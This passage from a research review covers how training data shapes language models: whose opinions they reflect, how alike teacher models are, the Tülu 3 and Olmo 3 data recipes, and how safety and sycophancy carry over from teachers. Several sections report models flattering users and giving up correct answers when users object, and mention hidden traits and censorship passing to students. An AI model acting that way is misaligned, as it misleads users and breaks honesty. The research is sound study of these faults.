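*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Li and colleagues built their culture data from this dataset. Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

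One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. So even the populations whose answers were closest to the model's overall could differ greatly from it on a particular question.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback, most of which came from North Americans. To their surprise, the amount had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This result weakens the case that human feedback caused the slant in OpenAI's models, which also differed from one another in ways other than the feedback they had received.

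A model's survey answers also may not match its behavior. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured would appear in conversation, where a model can hedge or decline. The models tuned with human feedback rarely refused a multiple-choice question, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%, although developers encourage such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. Similarly, a model's stated opinion on safety at work does not show which delivery route it would choose as a manager.

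### Choices between answers

Asking people to choose between chatbot answers comes closer to ordinary use. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and the researchers encouraged them to bring up values and controversial topics. In the first turn of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models, then continued with their favourite.

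The models' rankings depended on who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among Africans. Different topics attract different people, which could explain part of this, but people still disagreed when they asked the same thing. One cluster of conversations that opened with the question of whether God exists included seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

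No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one among Americans was the favourite in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The rankings themselves no longer matter much, because the models date from 2023 and had to answer in about 50 words, and all participants spoke English.

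PRISM shows that people want different answers, but it doesn't show whether models offer them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured both. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of a Llama model.

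Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

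People in every country were spread widely around the middle. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Part of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person made only about 14 choices across the two dimensions. With seven choices on one dimension, the average for someone who picked at random would vary by about 0.15 from one attempt to the next. But noise can't explain why people centred on the balanced answers while every model leaned the same way. This difference is the best evidence in these studies that teachers leave out values many people hold.

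### Whether several teachers restore the variety

When several teachers write the data, the answers follow the weighted average of the teachers' distributions. Suppose 60% of people hold a view and three teachers express it 100%, 95% and 90% of the time. A student trained on equal shares of their answers expresses it 95% of the time, 35 points too often. If the third teacher expressed it 20% of the time, the average would be about 72%. Mixing teachers helps when they err in different directions. It worked for Tang and Yen because the second teacher did not accept harm as readily as the first.

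Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that different models often resemble one another too closely for this. They sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine between their vectors from an embedding model. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

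The only baseline Jiang and colleagues gave for these figures was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. The lowest average between models, 0.71, is within that range. But the original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

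Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models favour the river as a metaphor for time. It appeared in 90% of the original answers and in about 80% of the answers from 15 newer models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers, so neither shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. Similar metaphors are also weak evidence of similar values.

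Zhang and colleagues' results bear more directly on the choice of teachers, because they trained models on the answers. They took PRISM's requests and had the GPT-4o judge mark which answer to each best expressed a given value, such as traditional values. They then tried to shift two Llama models towards that value by prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The candidate answers came from three sources:

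| Source of the answers | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One Llama model, sampled independently | Close to no change |
| 21 models, sampled independently | Close to no change |
| One Llama model, asked for four answers with diverse values | Preferred to the original model about 70–90% of the time |

The answers from 21 teachers varied too little to learn from, but a single teacher produced enough variety when the prompt asked for it. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. The new prompt, which did not name these values, raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently express such values but rarely did so by default.

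The same judge marked the training data and scored the results, so the win rates may reflect its quirks. On hand-labelled pairs, it was right 86% of the time for the first dimension and 78% for the second. The same judge scored all three sources, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

### The same questions put to human feedback

Human feedback doesn't automatically bring back the missing 40%. To begin with, few people supply it. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and the other public collections vary greatly in size:

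| Collection | Comparisons | People | People per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless answers | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small or narrow group decides for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how other people rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Letting only men choose tended to leave other Americans worse off. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that the public rated slightly better on average than the picks of representative groups, but non-white people rated them worse.

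A representative group doesn't solve the problem if one reward model then pools its choices, because the preference stage pushes a model towards the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the first-stage model gives each answer half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution of the preference stage gives answer A 98% of the time. On such a question, full optimisation against human feedback removes the minority's answer almost as completely as a teacher that always gives the majority's answer.

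Existing reward models seem to handle disagreement badly too. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models and four model judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well where annotators disagreed, and where the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop is statistical, because when average ratings lie close together, chance accounts for more of the differences between them and any correlation falls. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the reward models themselves.

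People can also only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model never writes a religious answer, adding more religious annotators won't teach it to.

### Annotators who prefer agreement to accuracy

Human feedback can also reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Sharma and colleagues who tested GPT-4's feedback, examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors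 of which answer people chose, though people also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the team wrote requests in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the error. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases, and above a correction without an explanation in 95% of all cases. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually persuasive answers. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt reduced its bias toward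 agreement.

These preferences need not be the main source of the habit. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up by testing three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Averaged over the three families, the rates of sycophantic answers in per cent were:

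| Behaviour | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| Repeats the user's opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Flatters or indulges the user in personal matters | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised two of the three behaviours much more. Yang and colleagues also scored training datasets by how strongly they activated each model's internal representation of sycophancy, and the highest-scoring were all instruction datasets.

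Leaving out human feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that a model avoids this fault. If the teachers that wrote the instruction data were tuned on human preferences, their students may learn it from the answers. Newer evidence also suggests that people's preference for validation is weaker than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data, including Community Alignment, and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

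### Remedies with human and generated data

Larger and more varied groups of annotators address the problem of who decides. Community Alignment collects several judgements on the same request, which lets a developer tell a real division of opinion from one person's mistake. PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it and to that person's own short description of how a model should behave. This makes it possible to train different models for different people. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which experiments with this approach, few other datasets have the features that personalised fine-tuning requires.

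A group's own writing or broadcasts can also supply the missing views. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, 2023) trained language models on particular online news, television or radio sources. The models' answers helped predict how people who followed those sources would answer American surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were better for people who followed the news closely. This is one of the few studies that train a model and then compare it with a survey, but the training text came from news media, not a teacher model.

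The easiest remedy with generated data is to ask the teacher model to answer as a member of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group in question, but the improvement was similar for nearly all groups, so the groups that had been represented worst remained so.

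Asking a model to answer from a particular viewpoint can also produce a caricature. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen "acceptable". Instruction data written this way would replace a missing opinion with a stereotype. Even when the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers stayed closest to those of Western countries.

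Asking for a range of answers avoids having to describe a group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried Zhang and colleagues' prompt and five rewordings that asked for more original metaphors. Under the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a model could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the main gain was a more even spread of answers across ideas.

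Training data that covers a variety of values doesn't necessarily reflect how common each one is among people. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards one value at a time and did not test whether a model could reflect a population's mixture. A teacher model can write 600 answers for one view and 400 for the other, but someone has to find out that people divide 60 to 40. A random sample of 600 people would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. The sample is small compared with a set of human preference labels, but it covers only one question, and people may divide differently on the next.

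## What released models and developers' reports show

Some developers publish who or what wrote each part of a model's training data. Their reports show how far language models have already replaced people in producing this data, and tests of the released models show some of the effects.

### Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 340B

In 2024, developers of large open models still disagreed about whether they needed human preference data. Lambert compared the recipes for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B in his newsletter, Interconnects. Both companies used models to write instruction data, and both generated data and trained on it over several rounds. Meta also bought human preference data, and Lambert estimated from Llama 2's figures and rumours that it probably spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more. Nvidia used a large amount of generated data instead. Apple also kept human preference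 data that year, but let models replace human-written answers in some domains.

Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said in an interview that he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences. He thought training on them cost less and gave better results than collecting more instructions. Consistent with this, Lambert wrote that Nemotron was "largely not seen as a comparably strong fine-tune".

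That is the model's reputation, and nobody had run a controlled test. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron also differed in their pretraining, so a difference in quality can't be attributed to who supplied the preferences. Lambert himself considered it an open question how much of the human work a model judge could take over.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has since released two families of open models whose preference data came from models. *Tulu 3* (2024), with Lambert as its first author, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe the data in detail. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table compares their sources with InstructGPT's:

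| Model | Requests | Answers | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors and customers | Contractors | Contractors |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Chatbot users, volunteers, expert workers, older datasets, GPT-4o | GPT-4o and other models, with some human answers from older datasets | GPT-4o's ratings |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Public collections, some written by users and many generated | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | A fixed rule that prefers Qwen3-32B's answer to Qwen3-0.6B's |
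| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Similar collections, plus generated tasks that require tools | GPT-4.1 and other models, with older datasets | The same rule, plus GPT-4.1's judgements |

Tülu 3's instruction data has 939,344 requests. Fewer than 2% come from the two collections that volunteers and expert workers wrote as instruction data, though some of the older datasets also contain human text. Another 11% are real users' requests to a chatbot, with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o wrote about 30% of the requests. For variety, the team had it write from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. It wrote mathematics and programming problems and instructions with precise constraints, so the personas varied the tasks rather than the values in the data.

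For the preference data, four models answered each request. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges hardly changed the trained model's average benchmark score, which stayed between 56.6 and 57.3.

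Ai2 used no judge at this stage for Olmo 3 Think. The preferred answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, much like Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb for ALMoST. An early 7-billion-parameter version had an average score of 70.3. More supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the score to 64.5, while using DPO to train the model to prefer those same answers to the small model's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

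Olmo's student had already learned from stronger answers than Qwen3-32B's, and imitating the weaker ones set it back, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one. This limits how far one can generalize Sharma and Keh's result that AI feedback adds little once the best available teacher has written the instruction data.

*Olmo 3* describes preference training, the second stage of post-training, as a method that earlier work used mainly to align models with human values and that Ai2 now uses to make a model more capable. The preference data for Olmo 3 Think records how a large model's answers differ from a small one's, whatever those differences are, while InstructGPT's recorded what about 40 contractors liked.

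A third stage, reinforcement learning, uses programs to check mathematics, code and precise instructions. For open-ended chat, Qwen3-32B grades each answer from 0 to 1. At the end, Ai2's researchers try out candidate versions in what they call "vibe tests". For Olmo 3 Instruct, they nearly always liked the versions trained to be brief, and accepted lower benchmark scores after DPO to get them. These tests are also human feedback, but from a small team choosing between finished models.

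### One base model, with and without bought preferences

Ai2 fine-tuned Tülu 3 from the same pretrained models that Meta used for Llama 3.1 Instruct. This makes for a better comparison than Llama against Nemotron, since one developer used bought human preferences and the other used GPT-4o's. *Tulu 3* gives these scores:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
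|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 62.9 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.2 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.1 | 55.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 75.2 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 88.3 |

On these tests, a developer that bought no preference labels matched or beat one that had paid millions for them. But the comparison favours Tülu 3, because Ai2 chose its data by how much it raised scores on these same tests, and AlpacaEval's usual judge comes from the same company as GPT-4o. The two recipes also differ in their instruction data. And GPT-4o's ratings may reflect human feedback that OpenAI had collected, so Tülu 3 doesn't show that a model can do without such feedback altogether.

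The scores after each stage better show what a developer loses by stopping early. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval 2, about half the score of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Preference training raised this to 33.5. Judged this way, omitting preference training lowered Tülu's score far more than omitting human feedback from that training did.

But the same preference training lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 87.2, and in the 70-billion-parameter model from 94.4 to 89.0. This may be partly because none of GPT-4o's four criteria covered whether an answer could do harm, and a careful refusal can look unhelpful. In Olmo 3 the effect was smaller and less consistent. Preference training raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's safety score by 1.9 points and lowered the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's by 3.2.

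These results fit Google DeepMind's finding that supervised fine-tuning determines most of Gemini's measured safety. However, they provide little evidence about human feedback, because neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 used human labels in the second stage.

### What closed developers disclose

The companies with the most widely used models publish much less about their data. Anthropic described Constitutional AI in 2022, and Lambert says in his 2026 lecture that the company still uses a constitution but has changed its methods substantially. Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini revealed that a teacher model had produced fine-tuning answers, but they investigated particular traits and did not fully describe the data. Lambert's 2024 post reports only a rumour that OpenAI was training its next models largely on synthetic text. He also guessed that companies already knew the value of such data when they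 banned customers from training on their models' outputs.

In the lecture, Lambert suggests that the leading companies' advantage may come less from preference labels than from their users' requests and the feedback implicit in how people use a product. An open developer can't buy either from a data vendor. He also says evaluation still needs people. A model judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but someone has to check its grades against human judgements to know what they mean.

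Lambert also describes a change in which models serve as teachers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, separate groups trained specialist teachers in areas such as mathematics or code, and each company then distilled its teachers into one final student. In self-distillation, which Cursor used for its programming model Composer 2.5, a judge looks for mistakes in the model's work and inserts a hint at each one. The model then learns to continue without the hint as it would have with it.

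When a teacher model scores a student's answers token by token, both models normally need to divide text into the same tokens, so this kind of distillation works best within one company's family of models. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that hidden traits are also most likely to pass between models in the same family. A company that distils its own specialist models avoids inheriting a competitor's faults, but it may copy its own faults more faithfully.

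### Names, political values and refusals

A model trained on ChatGPT's answers can learn to say that OpenAI made it. To prevent this in Tülu 3, Ai2 removed answers with information about models or their developers and filtered for keywords such as "OpenAI". It then wrote 24 requests and answers by hand and repeated each one ten times. For Olmo 3, the filters also remove other models' cutoff dates, and the training data includes 290 requests about the model's identity. In the preference data, Ai2 filtered only the preferred answers. If a rejected answer names another company, DPO pushes the model away from that answer.

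These precautions show that the developers consider the problem real, but not how often a model trained on unfiltered answers would name the wrong developer. Even a measured rate would be hard to interpret, because chatbot transcripts are common on the web, and a model could pick up the phrase "as a model trained by OpenAI" in pretraining without being fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. To find the cause, a developer would have to fine-tune the same base model on filtered and unfiltered answers and compare the two resulting models.

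Olmo 3 Think's main teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, come from Chinese companies, so Ai2 also discarded reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" or contained too many Chinese characters. *R1dacted* provides mixed evidence on whether this was necessary. DeepSeek's own distilled models lost nearly all of R1's censorship, but training another student model on a handful of R1's censored answers was enough to pass the censorship on. The filter could therefore have mattered a great deal if the training data contained even a few such answers, but there may have been none to remove.

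Developers want students to copy some traits, including refusals. GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in Tülu 3's safety data, which covers both dangerous requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. When Ai2 left this data out, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score after supervised fine-tuning fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. Because only the data changed, this is clearer evidence than most that the examples taught the student much of its caution. But that caution may not be specific to GPT-4o, since another teacher, or a person, might have written refusals that worked as well.

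### Safety after learning from a reasoning model

Models that learned to reason from a larger model's worked answers often do badly on safety tests. *Olmo 3* reports safety scores of 54.0 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 31.6 for OpenThinker3-7B, which is from the project that compiled the OpenThoughts 3 data. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, scored 73.4 on the same tests.

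The low scores could come from a teacher model that doesn't refuse when it should, or from the choice of requests. OpenThoughts 3 consists of problems in mathematics, code and science, with answers from QwQ-32B. A student model trained only on these problems gets no examples of when to refuse, however good its teacher is at refusing, and it may forget what it learned earlier. Reasoning at length may also lower the score by itself. Qwen3 8B scored 78.4 when it answered directly and 68.3 when it reasoned first, with the same weights.

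The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 can be compared on more similar requests, because both learned from three safety collections, in similar amounts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for the Think version. The Instruct version's data built on the earlier Ai2 collections, in which OpenAI's models had written many of the answers. Ai2 replaced the oldest answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 65.8 for safety and the Instruct model scored 89.5.

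The gap of almost 24 points is more than twice the one between Qwen3's two modes, so the teachers may well account for some of it. But Ai2 made the Instruct model by training the Think model further, so the Instruct model had seen both sets of answers. The two versions also differ in the rest of their data. As with Llama and Nemotron, too much changed at once to tell how much of the gap is due to the teachers.

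### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

The strongest evidence that a teacher's fault reached a released model concerns Olmo 3's preference data. It comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on steering vectors. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

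The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the DPO stage with different parts of the data. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the increase. The pairs made by the fixed rule, with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, brought the rate to 35%. When the researchers reversed the preference in those pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

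Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the mathematics of DPO explains why that ratio matters. Let $p_C$ be the distribution of answers from the model that writes every preferred answer, and $p_R$ that of the model that writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the larger model gives in to an objection 20% of the time and the smaller one 1%. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal solution multiplies the student's odds of giving in by about 25. A student that started at 12% would end up at 77%, far above either teacher. Training on the contrast between two teachers can therefore amplify a teacher's bias, which perfect imitation can't do. Real students change much less, partly because training stops early and partly because the data rarely includes such objections.

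Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models using pairs of teacher models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the students. Six other preference-training methods raised the students' sycophancy rate at least as much as direct preference optimization (DPO) did. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much, so a developer who stopped after this first stage would have avoided most of the increase.

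As with imprinting, reading the data would not have revealed the trait. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and the model never wrongly backed down. The preferred answers did not agree with users more often in general either, since a model judge found agreement in 5.9% of them and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not solve the problem, and about 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce the full effect.

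Swapping the labels left the requests unchanged, so the requests can't be the cause. But the swap doesn't separate sycophancy from the other differences between large and small models. In these families the larger models usually gave in more often, so the pairs with the widest gap in sycophancy tended to have a wide gap in ability too. The student may have learned to resemble a larger model in many ways, including giving in. The test also told models to answer without explanation, and they might behave differently in a conversation where they can defend an answer. All the students had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the same mechanism may not fully explain sycophancy in larger models.

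This result may be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training hardly affects sycophancy, because they averaged over three families of models, and the families differ. In the released Tülu 3, whose preference data consisted of answers from many models rated by GPT-4o, the sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced that data with answers from the Qwen pair, the rate more than doubled. To avoid this, they suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models.

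Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data and a copy of the model after each stage, which made it possible to trace the fault this far. The study had to be limited to the Olmo and Tülu families because few developers release both. Even for Tülu 3, the expected rate could not be calculated because the data does not record which model wrote each answer. With most released models, an outsider can measure a trait but can't repeat the training with another teacher model to find out where it came from.
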